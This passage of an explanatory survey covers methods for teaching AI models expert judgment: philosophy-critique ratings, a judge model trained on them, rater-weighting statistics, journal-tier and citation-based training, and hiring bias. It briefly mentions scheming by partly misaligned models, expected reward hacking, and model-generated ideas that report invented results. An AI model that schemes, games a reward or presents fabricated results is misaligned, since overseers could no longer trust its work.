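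Another critique locates the "ought" in the second premise. If all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques reach the same conclusion, so a test that checked only conclusions would score them the same. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 and called it excellent.

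### What discussion changed

To find out how much experts agree, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rate some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours over two meetings discussing their differences and revising their ratings, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed.

The researchers measured the gap between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences on each dimension, where 0 means identical ratings. Individual raters were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average before discussion and 0.058 to 0.069 away afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away. The largest initial disagreements mostly came from different readings of the texts or different views of how much detail a critique needs to refute something. In one case, raters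 who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true came to agree closely about the critique's strength, as the researchers had hoped.

Emery Cooper, the main rater, had also rechecked nearly all her ratings of these critiques before the discussion. Her first ratings were 0.123 from the final average and her rechecked ones were 0.077 from it, so she moved closer to the final average without any help from colleagues. She could consult AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they added little. The final average includes her own ratings, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would against an independent standard.

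Three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique of the view that only interference by others can make people less free, so lack of money doesn't. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall and the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, because they differed about how compelling the example is. Rating arguments doesn't remove such disagreements, because some arguments are largely appeals to intuition.

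The six raters worked on the project together. Four of them wrote the paper and thanked the other two in it for helpful discussions. In mock grant panels, discussion also brought the members of each panel closer to agreement, but it brought the panels no closer to each other. Nobody has reported a test in which a second team of philosophers, with different training, rates the same 52 critiques and holds its own discussion. If the two teams' final averages matched, that would be much better evidence that both had found something in the arguments.

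### A ceiling of 0.85

By August 2026, LMCA contained 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, a model's score in the current version is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Because expert ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate from the agreement between raters that an ideal judge would score about 85.

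If this limit is the square root of the reliability of the ratings, as in the simple model of a noise ceiling, the reliability is about 0.72, or about twice the average for journal reviewers. The mixture of items may explain part of the difference. The average overall rating in the 2025 release was only a little above 0.3, and the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak. Including items that are obviously bad raises reliability, as unfunded applications did in the NIH data. Experts might agree much less about which of two good critiques is better.

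If only one person rated each item in a dataset, we can't measure how well raters agree with one another, so we can't estimate how well a model could agree with them. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models on 13,952 pairs of arguments, each judged by only one crowdworker. The best model's agreement with the crowdworkers had a kappa of 0.493. This could mean that the model judges arguments badly, or that it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.

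LMCA has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and most have no second rating, so a model trained on the dataset learns mainly from her. She may be an excellent judge, but if she undervalues a certain kind of intuitive example, the model can learn to do the same and score better for it. The critique about freedom offers a simple check, since a rating of about 0.35 would match Cooper's and 0.75 would match the other raters'. Testing the model on a few dozen such cases held out of training would show whether it had learned her particular views or something the raters share.

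### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026. ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. ACCoRD measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For instance, a model shouldn't rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The index uses 567 of these constraints, which the researchers checked by hand. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. One specialist wrote most of them, and a second validated them all. A perfect score is attainable on both ACCoRD and DTBench, at least in principle, while LMCA's ceiling is 85, so the ceiling of the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91.

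On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Claude Fable 5 scored lower, though it did better than Opus 5 on many other tests. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. DTBench had little room left to measure improvement, since Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly, and the researchers loosely expected LMCA to start saturating about a year later. Once models approach 85 on LMCA, further gains will be hard to interpret, because a model could exceed the ceiling by learning one rater's habits.

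Some people don't want these scores to rise. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that today's partly misaligned models don't scheme in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether a small number of expert ratings can improve a model's judgment. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model of moderate size, on a few hundred LMCA critiques. The judge reads the position and the critique, then assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. The researchers chose this design partly because experts can rate a critique much faster than they can write example reasoning for a judge to imitate.

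The untrained Qwen model judged almost as well without written reasoning as with it. The researchers measured how often a judge ranks two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting an error more heavily when the expert saw a bigger difference between them. Qwen's error was 0.108 with a direct rating and 0.100 with reasoning. Reasoning lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, from 0.065 to 0.050. In the 2025 experiments, switching on models' built-in reasoning had sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, usually by a small amount.

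The training target is a spread of scores around the expert's rating. If the expert's rating is μ, the target probability of digit k is proportional to

e^(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the spread. With μ = 6 and σ = 1, for example, the digit 6 gets about 40%, 5 and 7 get 24% each, and 4 and 8 get 5% each. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards these.

Simply training the model's average rating to match the expert's rating would let it match a 5 by putting half its probability on 1 and half on 9, as if the critique were either terrible or superb. If the expert gave a 6, training on that digit alone would avoid this problem, but it would penalise a 7 as heavily as a 0. Spreading the target probability over nearby ratings treats a rating close to the expert's as a small error, which suits ratings that the expert might change by a point on another day.

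The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. The trained judge beat the original model on all five test sets and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement was in scoring weak critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model scored 29% of them 0.9 or higher, and the trained judge scored none that high. For 42 equally weak critiques by people, the share fell from 10% to zero.

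The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for a good argument. But the researchers had used AI judges to select some of the model-written critiques, so the selected critiques were more likely than usual to fool an AI judge. The 29% therefore probably overstates how often the original model would make this mistake on ordinary text.

The trained judge could also have learned to score well by guessing who wrote each critique. In LMCA, critiques that sound like a language model wrote them are usually weak, and long ones by the research team are almost always strong. To test for this shortcut, the researchers had the critiques reworded. The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model, so it had not just memorised the wording of the training data.

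The rewriting test can't rule out shortcuts that survive a paraphrase. A weak critique written by a model typically makes a generic point, such as that the position ignores some complexity, and rewording the critique doesn't change that. The judge may have learned to mark down generic points, which is usually right, without being able to tell when one is decisive. A harder test would use critiques that look generic but succeed, and detailed ones that fail, such as the first critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument with a few more sentences of explanation.

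Translation into Mandarin changes the surface more thoroughly. Here the results were mixed, and on two of the five test sets the trained judge did worse than the original. The researchers suspect that they had stopped training too early. On one division of the data they trained for twelve passes instead of three, using fewer critiques:

| Error on the same test set | Before training | Three passes | Twelve passes |
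|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

After the longer training, the judge did almost equally well in both languages, so it probably isn't relying on English style as a shortcut, though this result comes from one split of a small dataset. All the scores measure agreement with expert ratings that come mostly from Cooper, so a higher score could mean that the judge evaluates arguments better or only that it predicts her ratings better. The researchers haven't yet used the judge to train another model, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when somebody does.

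### Weighting experts without an answer key

When several experts judge each item, a developer can weight them by their estimated accuracy instead of relying on one person or counting everyone equally. Statisticians have known since the 1970s how to estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone.

The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who applied it to anaesthetists' assessments of whether patients were fit for surgery. For a grant panel it would work like this:

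1. Take the majority's verdict on each proposal as a provisional answer.
2. Calculate how often each reviewer says "fund" when the provisional answer is "fund", and how often when it is "reject".
3. Work out again how probable it is that each proposal deserves funding, giving more weight to the reviewers who made fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

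If a reviewer is right with probability p on good and bad proposals alike, her vote gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the first can outvote five of the second kind but not six.

Three raters are enough to learn p, the probability that a rater is right, without knowing any right answers, if their errors are independent. Let c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect judge. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so twice their rate of agreement, minus one, equals the product of their c values. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of proposals, Ann and Cara on 66%, and Ben and Cara on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then Ann's c squared is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so her c is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same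 calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara.

The calculation can give wrong answers when experts make the same mistakes because they were trained together. Suppose Ben and Cara are both right 70% of the time, but had the same supervisor and always give the same verdict. They agree with each other 100% of the time and with Ann 66% of the time. The calculation then gives an accuracy of 100% for Ben and Cara and 66% for Ann, although Ann is still right 90% of the time. Later statisticians have extended the model to allow for correlated errors, but the extended models need more raters or extra assumptions about which raters are likely to err together.

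Anthropologists developed almost the same mathematics to learn what a community believes when its members know its beliefs unequally well and the anthropologist doesn't know them at all. *Culture as Consensus* (1986), by Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder, presents this method as cultural consensus theory. The theory assumes that an informant either knows the community's answer or guesses. For yes-or-no questions with unbiased guessing, the probability of knowing, called competence, equals c in the previous example. The method gives more weight to more competent informants when it reconstructs the community's answers.

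The theory includes a check for whether a single set of answers exists. Researchers run a factor analysis on the agreement between informants and look for a first factor that is, by convention, at least three times as large as the second. In data from Guatemala, women shared beliefs about which illnesses are contagious, but not about which need "hot" or "cold" remedies. A funder could run the same check on its reviewers. If two factors are of similar size, the panel probably contains two schools of thought, and a model trained on the weighted average would represent neither.

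Romney and his colleagues were open that they were estimating how well an informant knows what the culture believes. Those beliefs can be wrong even when they are unanimous, as when a whole community is mistaken about which illnesses are contagious. Dawid and Skene's method produces the same kind of number, but it is called accuracy, which makes it easier to forget that agreement is the only evidence for it.

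### The surprisingly popular answer

Both methods tend to favour the majority, so they fail when most people share a mistake and only a few know better. In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy suggest asking each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

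One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect many others to get it wrong. The rule picks "no" because it receives more votes than the group as a whole predicted. Across several kinds of question, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting.

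Suppose 60% of a grant panel votes to fund a proposal, but the panellists predicted on average that 75% would. "Reject" gets the other 40% of the votes, against a predicted 25%. The rule selects "reject" because it got more votes than predicted, even though most of the panel voted to fund.

This is sensible under the following assumptions. A good proposal would impress 90% of the panel, while a bad one from a famous laboratory would still impress 60%, because its flaw is hard to spot. Everyone knows these figures and starts out believing the proposal has a 4 in 7 chance of being good.

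- By Bayes' theorem, a panellist who is impressed now thinks the chance is two in three. She votes to fund, and predicts that 80% of the panel will do the same.
- A panellist who is not impressed thinks the chance is one in four. He votes to reject, and predicts that 67.5% of the panel will vote to fund.
- If the proposal is bad, 60% of the panel is impressed. The average prediction is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 67.5, or 75%.

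Every panelist predicts a vote between 60% and 90%, because none of them is certain whether the proposal is good or bad. A vote of 60% is what a bad proposal would get, so the panel as a whole has the evidence to reject it, even though most members voted to fund it. The rule reaches this verdict without anyone having to know in advance that bad proposals get 60% and good ones get 90%.

The rule builds on Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), which proposes paying people for answers that nobody can verify. Part of each person's payment depends on the logarithm of a ratio, which is the share of people who gave the same answer divided by the geometric mean of the shares the group predicted. In the grant example, a vote to fund earns −0.22 and a vote to reject earns 0.50. The rest of the payment rewards accurate predictions. Prelec proved that in a large group whose members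 share the same starting beliefs, telling the truth is each person's best strategy if everyone else does so too. A developer could use such payments to discourage raters from clicking at random or giving the answer they think is expected.

### Truth or the dominant school?

Prelec and his colleagues tested their rule on questions with known answers. One test asked art professionals and students about modern artworks, but only about their market prices, which sales had settled. These tests don't show how the rule performs when reviewers disagree about what is worth funding.

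Suppose the proposal has no hidden flaw and all the panellists understand it perfectly. 60% want to fund it because they value safe, useful projects, and 40% want to reject it because they value bold ones. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences, which Lee Ross and colleagues named the false consensus effect in 1977. If the cautious majority expects 85% of the panel to vote to fund and the bold minority correctly expects 60%, the average prediction is again 75%, and the rule again selects "reject". The minority doesn't know anything that the majority has missed, and it wins only because the majority misjudged its own size. If the bold reviewers had been more outspoken, so that everyone expected an even split, the rule would have selected "fund" with the same votes.

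On questions of value, the methods go wrong in different directions. Dawid and Skene's method and cultural consensus theory give extra weight to people who agree with the rest of the panel, so they increase the largest school's influence. The surprisingly popular rule favours the school that the panel underestimates, which may be a small one. Neither result shows that one school's values are better. A funder who wants both kinds of project has to choose how many of each to support, because no weighting of the votes can determine that.

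The two versions of the panel have identical votes and predictions, but the funder can tell them apart by asking the dissenters for their reasons and showing these to the majority. If the dissenters have spotted a flaw, many of the others should change their votes once they see it, and a developer has good grounds for training on the minority's verdict. If the dissenters just prefer bolder research, most of the majority will understand the reason but keep their votes.

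## Can a model learn judgment from past decisions and citations?

Collecting verdicts from experts is slow and expensive, but journals, funders and employers already have decades of recorded decisions. A developer who trains on those records gets thousands of verdicts without paying for new reviews. The verdicts include any mistakes the original deciders made.

### Journal tiers as labels

Gong and colleagues call such records "institutional traces". A single referee is unreliable, but a field's ranking of its journals reflects many thousands of editorial decisions, so the journal that published a paper is evidence of how the field rates that kind of work. They tested in eight social sciences whether a model could learn from this evidence.

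1. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited.
2. A language model condensed each published article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words. The pitch gave the research question, the gap in earlier work, the approach and the claimed contribution, but not the results, the authors or the journal.
3. The researchers fine-tuned small models to read a pitch and name the tier of the journal that had published the article. Each field supplied between 2,094 and 5,593 training pitches, and fine-tuning the cheapest commercial model cost about $10 per field.
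4. They tested the models on articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The best fine-tuned model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). In management, the researchers also tested people and 11 leading general-purpose models.

| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
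|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of 48 editors and editorial board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of 174 junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Individual editors and board members, on average | 36.2% |
| Leading general-purpose models, on average | 31.1% |

The experts' majority vote was based on only about three votes per pitch, because each expert rated eight pitches. The 41.6% also excludes 31 of the 120 pitches, where the vote was tied. More votes would probably have helped a little. When the researchers drew junior panels as small as the expert ones, the majority was right 36.1% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the full junior panel of about 21 votes per pitch.

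The experts' agreement on exact tiers was close to chance (a kappa of 0.047). Their agreement was higher, at 0.307, on a version of Krippendorff's alpha that counts near misses as partial agreement. They had a roughly similar sense of which ideas were better but disagreed about where one tier ended and the next began.

The general-purpose models had the same difficulty. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. The gap between fine-tuned and general-purpose models narrowed when they compared two pitches at a time and picked the better one. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right on 84.3% of 300 pairs, compared with 76.0% for the same model without fine-tuning and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. Much of the fine-tuned models' gain on the four-tier test therefore seems to come from knowing where the field sets the boundaries between tiers, and less from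 ranking ideas better.

### Confidence, short pitches and old decisions

In all eight fields, the fine-tuned models were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The best-calibrated model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 63 points for GPT-5.5. The models were right an average of 94.6% of the time on the 10% of pitches they were most confident about, although this was only 12 to 20 pitches per field. The experts' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

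Gong and colleagues therefore propose using such models for triage. The model would fast-track or reject the papers it classifies with high confidence, and people would read the rest. Fast rejection is riskier than fast-tracking because nobody would read the papers the model wrongly rejected, so those mistakes would not show up in the journal's records when they were used to train the next model.

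The learned skill can be fragile. When the researchers cut the pitches to 40 to 60 words, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had scored slightly higher on full pitches, so the standard test did not reveal that it relied on details missing from the short ones.

A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles, and it predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often. The researchers attribute this to rising standards, since top journals now receive more submissions and accept a smaller share. The older training set was also a quarter smaller, which may explain some of the lower score. A journal would have to keep retraining its model on new human decisions, so people would still have to make some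 of the decisions.

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached only 40.3%, which fits other evidence that reasoning adds little to judgments of taste. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the reward encouraged safe guesses. It gave 1 point for the correct tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, so a model that couldn't tell the tiers apart would average 0.40 by always naming a middle tier and 0.325 by always naming the top or bottom one.

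### Knowing ideas or knowing journals

The fine-tuned models were trained to predict the journal's tier, but the researchers asked the experts to rate the quality of each idea, then scored them on whether their ratings matched the tier. An editor who rated an idea as dull was marked wrong if a top journal had published it. The management models had also trained on 4,479 labelled examples, while the experts had seen none. The comparison would be fairer if the experts first studied a few hundred labelled pitches and then tried to guess the tier.

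Many journals also specialise, so the topic of a pitch can reveal its tier. The psychology list puts *Psychological Methods* in the strong tier, the *Journal of Happiness Studies* in the fair tier, and *Ecopsychology* and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* in the limited tier. A model could learn that pitches about religion usually belong in the limited tier without judging their quality, and it would then mark down an excellent one. This may partly explain why psychology had the highest accuracy, though Gong and colleagues credit the field's unusually standardised way of writing papers.

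The researchers respond to the general worry about surface cues by noting that models without fine-tuning scored near chance, even though they had probably read plenty about which journals are prestigious. But nobody had told those models which topics went with which tier, and fine-tuning could teach that. In a side experiment, the researchers gave general-purpose models a prompt that described the tiers by naming well-known journal lists. The models began listing journals in their reasoning and matching each pitch to one by topic and style. The researchers treated this as a leak and left it out of the main comparison. Even with this prompt, the models scored below the fine-tuned ones, so general knowledge of journals is not enough to match fine-tuning.

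GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on management alone, averaged 37.9% across the other seven fields, and the smaller models averaged 32% to 33%. If the models had learned a general sense of what makes a good idea, they should have scored higher in those fields, although each field also draws its tier boundaries differently. Comparing pitches on the same narrow topic from journals in different tiers would be a more direct test.

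Gong and colleagues say that a journal's tier is a proxy for quality. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because it was carried out badly, and a modest one can reach a top journal through excellent methods. They argue that the comparisons remain fair because this noise affects every judge equally. That argument holds for random noise but not for a consistent preference. If top journals favour familiar theories, a model trained on their choices gains points by learning to favour them too, while an expert who has considered and rejected that preference loses points. The researchers accept that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant approaches.

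Goldberg put his formulas for clinical psychologists to a harder test by scoring them against the patients' actual diagnoses. The journal experiment has no comparable answer to score against. It shows that a model can predict a field's decisions better than individual members of the field can, which would help an author choose where to submit. But this isn't evidence that editors would prefer the model's verdicts to their own after comparing the two.

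### Learning from citations

Citations come from readers, so they could in principle correct an editor's mistake. Gong and colleagues chose not to use them because citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did use citations, and worked on a much larger scale.

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of preprints, 83% of them in physics. The two papers in a pair come from the same subfield and about the same time, but one has at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap is at least 30% of the higher count. The judge model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. Citation counts stand in for taste, so a program can check each choice, and GRPO training gives the judge a reward of 1 for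 a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

On 1,000 test pairs, the best judge chose correctly 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4. The trained judge beat GPT-5.4 by 11 pairs, which could easily be due to chance, but it is a fairly small open model. The test pairs were also easier than the training pairs, because the citation counts within each pair differed by at least 32 and by at least 50%.

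The researchers then tried the judge on other material.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Referees' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online, in the news and in policy documents | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The conference result is the most interesting for an editor because referees score papers before anyone can count citations. But the researchers removed the papers on which referees disagreed most, then drew the pairs from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions. The two papers in a typical pair were 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale, so the test leaves out the choice among good papers, where human reviewers struggle most.

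### Fame and timing

Matching the dates within each pair stops the judge from simply choosing the older paper, but the citations may still be counted too early to show much. Tong and colleagues counted citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after the papers appeared. At one medical journal, citations didn't peak until the third year. The test on later papers therefore measures early attention, and a judge that does well on it might undervalue work that takes time to catch on.

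The effect of authors' fame on citations is harder to remove. The judge doesn't see authors' names but might recognize them from other signs, so the researchers tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist. They also tested it on another 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these sets, so the judge had learned more than which authors or subjects are popular.

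An abstract can still reveal a famous name. In one of the paper's examples, the judge compares Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper about a tool for extracting information from text. It picks the Gemini report, partly for its "brand power". The choice is sound as a forecast of citations, and the researchers count it as a success. But an editor who gave the same reason for accepting a manuscript would probably withdraw it after hearing a colleague repeat it.

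Tong and colleagues defend their use of citations by appealing to Hume's good critics. Those critics had to compare many works and put prejudice aside, but a researcher can cite a paper without doing either. Researchers sometimes cite papers to criticize them or merely to follow custom. Tong and colleagues concede that citations are an imperfect signal, that influential papers sometimes receive few citations at first, and that their controls can't remove every bias. They recommend using such systems to assist human judges, not replace them.

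They also used a small version of the judge to train a model to propose research ideas. This model reads a recent, highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Three leading language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those it wrote before training, and chose the trained model's ideas 81.5% of the time.

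Learning from citations accounts for only part of the result. When the researchers used the original judge, which had not yet learned from citations, the resulting policy still won 73.0% of its comparisons. The three models that evaluated the ideas also had to say which would be cited more, the same question used in training. No scientist rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out. In the published examples, the ideas are written as abstracts reporting successful experiments that never took place, so an evaluator may have been comparing invented results as well as ideas.

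### One researcher's taste

Journal tiers and citations both reflect a community's taste, which an individual researcher may not share. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each researcher. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, five for each of 400 real research requests. Three language models rated the same ideas. The team trained the reward models on ideas from 320 of the requests and tested how often they put pairs of ideas from the other 80 in the right order.

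| Whose ratings to predict | Trained on that person's ratings | Trained on the other person's | Trained on a language model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54% to 67% |
| Second researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% | 46% to 62% |

Most of what each model learned was common to both people, and personal taste added only 2 points for one model and 5 for the other. Language models' ratings were a poor substitute for either person's, though the comparison is inexact because the reward models trained on the language models' ratings also received a literature review.

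Personal ratings avoid the worry about journals because every label comes from the person whose judgment the model is meant to learn. The ratings may still be first impressions, and having raters rate the same items again would show how much of the remaining error comes from their inconsistency.

Gu and colleagues then trained a small policy for each researcher to propose ideas that the reward model scores highly. The first researcher preferred their policy's idea to one from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the second did so in 17 of 30. This is weak evidence that the policies did better, since 30 coin tosses give 19 or more heads about one time in ten. The training also subtracted points for general faults, such as presenting a hoped-for result as established. When a policy trained for one of the language models was tested, that model preferred the full system to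 a version without these deductions in 69 of 76 comparisons, and to a version without the taste model in 51 of 76, so the deductions seem to have mattered more than the taste model.

### How a model of past choices repeats them

The best-known attempt to learn hiring from past records was Amazon's, which the company abandoned. Amazon began building programs to review applicants' résumés in 2014, and by 2015 it had realised that the system didn't treat men and women alike when rating candidates for technical jobs, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The system gave each applicant one to five stars and had learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men, as Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) explains. It marked down graduates of certain women's colleges and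 résumés containing the word "women's", according to Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. Arab News also reports that the system's results were almost random.

This can happen even when nobody intends it. Suppose 800 men and 200 women with equally good records apply to a firm. Its recruiters interview 50% of the men (400) and 40% of the women (80), so women get 17% of the interviews.

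The firm now trains a model to predict whether a recruiter would interview an applicant. The model learns the recruiters' rates correctly and gives each man a score of 0.50 and each woman 0.40. The next year, 1,000 similar people apply, and the firm interviews the 480 with the highest scores, all of whom are men. Interviewing only the top scorers turns the recruiters' mild preference for men into a rule that excludes every woman.

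Deleting the applicant's sex from the data helps only partly. Suppose half of the women mention a women's club or college. Recruiters interviewed 40% of those 100 applicants and 49% of the other 900, so the model ranks the 100 last. If the firm fills its 480 interview places at random from the other 900, about 53 places (11%) go to women, which is still less than the recruiters gave them.

### Outcomes for the chosen

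A partial remedy is to train on the outcomes of decisions instead of the decisions themselves. If the women the firm interviewed did as well as the men, nothing in their results would lead a model to score women lower. But the selective-labels problem remains, because the firm has no results for the kinds of applicant it never interviewed. A model that avoids applicants whose results are hard to predict will keep leaving them out, which limits the data it can learn from next.

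Li and colleagues used the Fortune 500 firm's records to compare two ways of learning from outcomes. One model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and chose those with the highest estimates. The other, an exploring model, added a bonus to estimates that were more uncertain. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated chance of 20%, but the firm has seen hundreds of people like the first and hardly any like the second. The plausible range might run up to 22% for the first and 35% for the second. The exploring model ranks applicants by the top of the range, so it selects the second for an interview and learns from the result.

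| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Share Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model that chose the highest estimates | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models chose applicants whom the firm was far more likely to hire than those the recruiters chose, and both selected a larger share of women for interviews. Black and Hispanic applicants were rare in the records. The first model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it, with a hiring rate five points lower than the first model's. The exploring model selected more of these applicants because it had less data on them, not because it had a diversity target.

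The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues calculated them by giving more weight to interviewed applicants whose résumés resembled those of people the firm hadn't interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants of some kind, each of those interviews counts ten times. The estimates are reliable only if recruiters didn't choose using information missing from the data. That is plausible here because they saw little besides the résumé.

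The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, so a second check could compare the applicants chosen by strict screeners with those chosen by lenient ones. If screeners could sense quality that isn't in the data, the few applicants whom strict screeners chose should have done better, but they did not.

The firm's interviewers decide who is hired, so a model trained on hiring outcomes can reproduce their habits even as it drops those of the résumé screeners. For some employees, the researchers also had job ratings and promotions. Scores from the models trained on hiring outcomes were more positively related to both ratings and promotions than scores from a model trained to imitate the recruiters. The group was small, and everyone in it had already passed the firm's selection, but the comparison favours training on hiring outcomes over training on recruiters' choices.

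Editors could explore in the same way by sending reviewers a few manuscripts that the model would reject, and funders could do so by funding a few proposals that it is unsure about. But each trial requires a whole grant from a funder, rather than just an interview as it does for an employer, and somebody still has to judge whether the finished research was worth doing.

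## Can raters be helped to judge better before a model learns from them?

A developer who collects new ratings can choose the order in which raters judge, whether they talk to one another and whether an AI assists them. The developer can't improve the decisions that journals, funders and employers made years ago. Choices about how raters work can improve the new ratings or just make them more alike.

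### Scoring one quality at a time

An interviewer who likes a candidate in the first minute tends to score later answers more generously, which psychologists call the halo effect. Structured interviews reduce this effect by having the interviewer ask fixed questions about one quality and score that quality before moving on to the next.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes an interview he designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, and these impressions were almost useless for predicting who would do well. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including responsibility and sociability, using factual questions about the recruit's past. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving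 an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old impressions had, and the intuitive score the interviewers gave after rating the traits did just as well as the sum.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), turned this idea into a procedure for large business decisions, the mediating assessments protocol. One of its essential purposes, Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald, is "to delay intuition". A grant panel could use it like this:

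1. Before anyone reads a proposal, the funder lists a few qualities to assess, such as importance, design and feasibility.
2. Reviewers assess each quality without seeing the scores for the others. Ideally, different people handle different qualities.
3. The panel takes up one quality at a time. Members write down their own scores, discuss them and score again.
4. Only then does each member give an overall verdict, which may differ from the sum of the parts.

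The protocol's designers meant it mainly to reduce noise, according to *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an excerpt from the book *Noise*. They drew on research about hiring, which is good evidence for scoring qualities separately but doesn't test the whole procedure on grants or manuscripts. The protocol won't remove a bias that all the reviewers share, such as favouring famous universities. It may make the bias easier to notice, though, because the bias should affect feasibility scores more than importance scores.

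### Does discussion make a panel more accurate?

Scoring before discussion stops the first speaker from influencing everyone else, and it gives the developer a record of what each person thought. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation, goes further by keeping the experts apart. A coordinator collects their anonymous estimates and reasons, sends everyone a summary and asks them to revise, usually several times. The experts can learn from one another's reasons without knowing whose they are, so rank and confidence should matter less.

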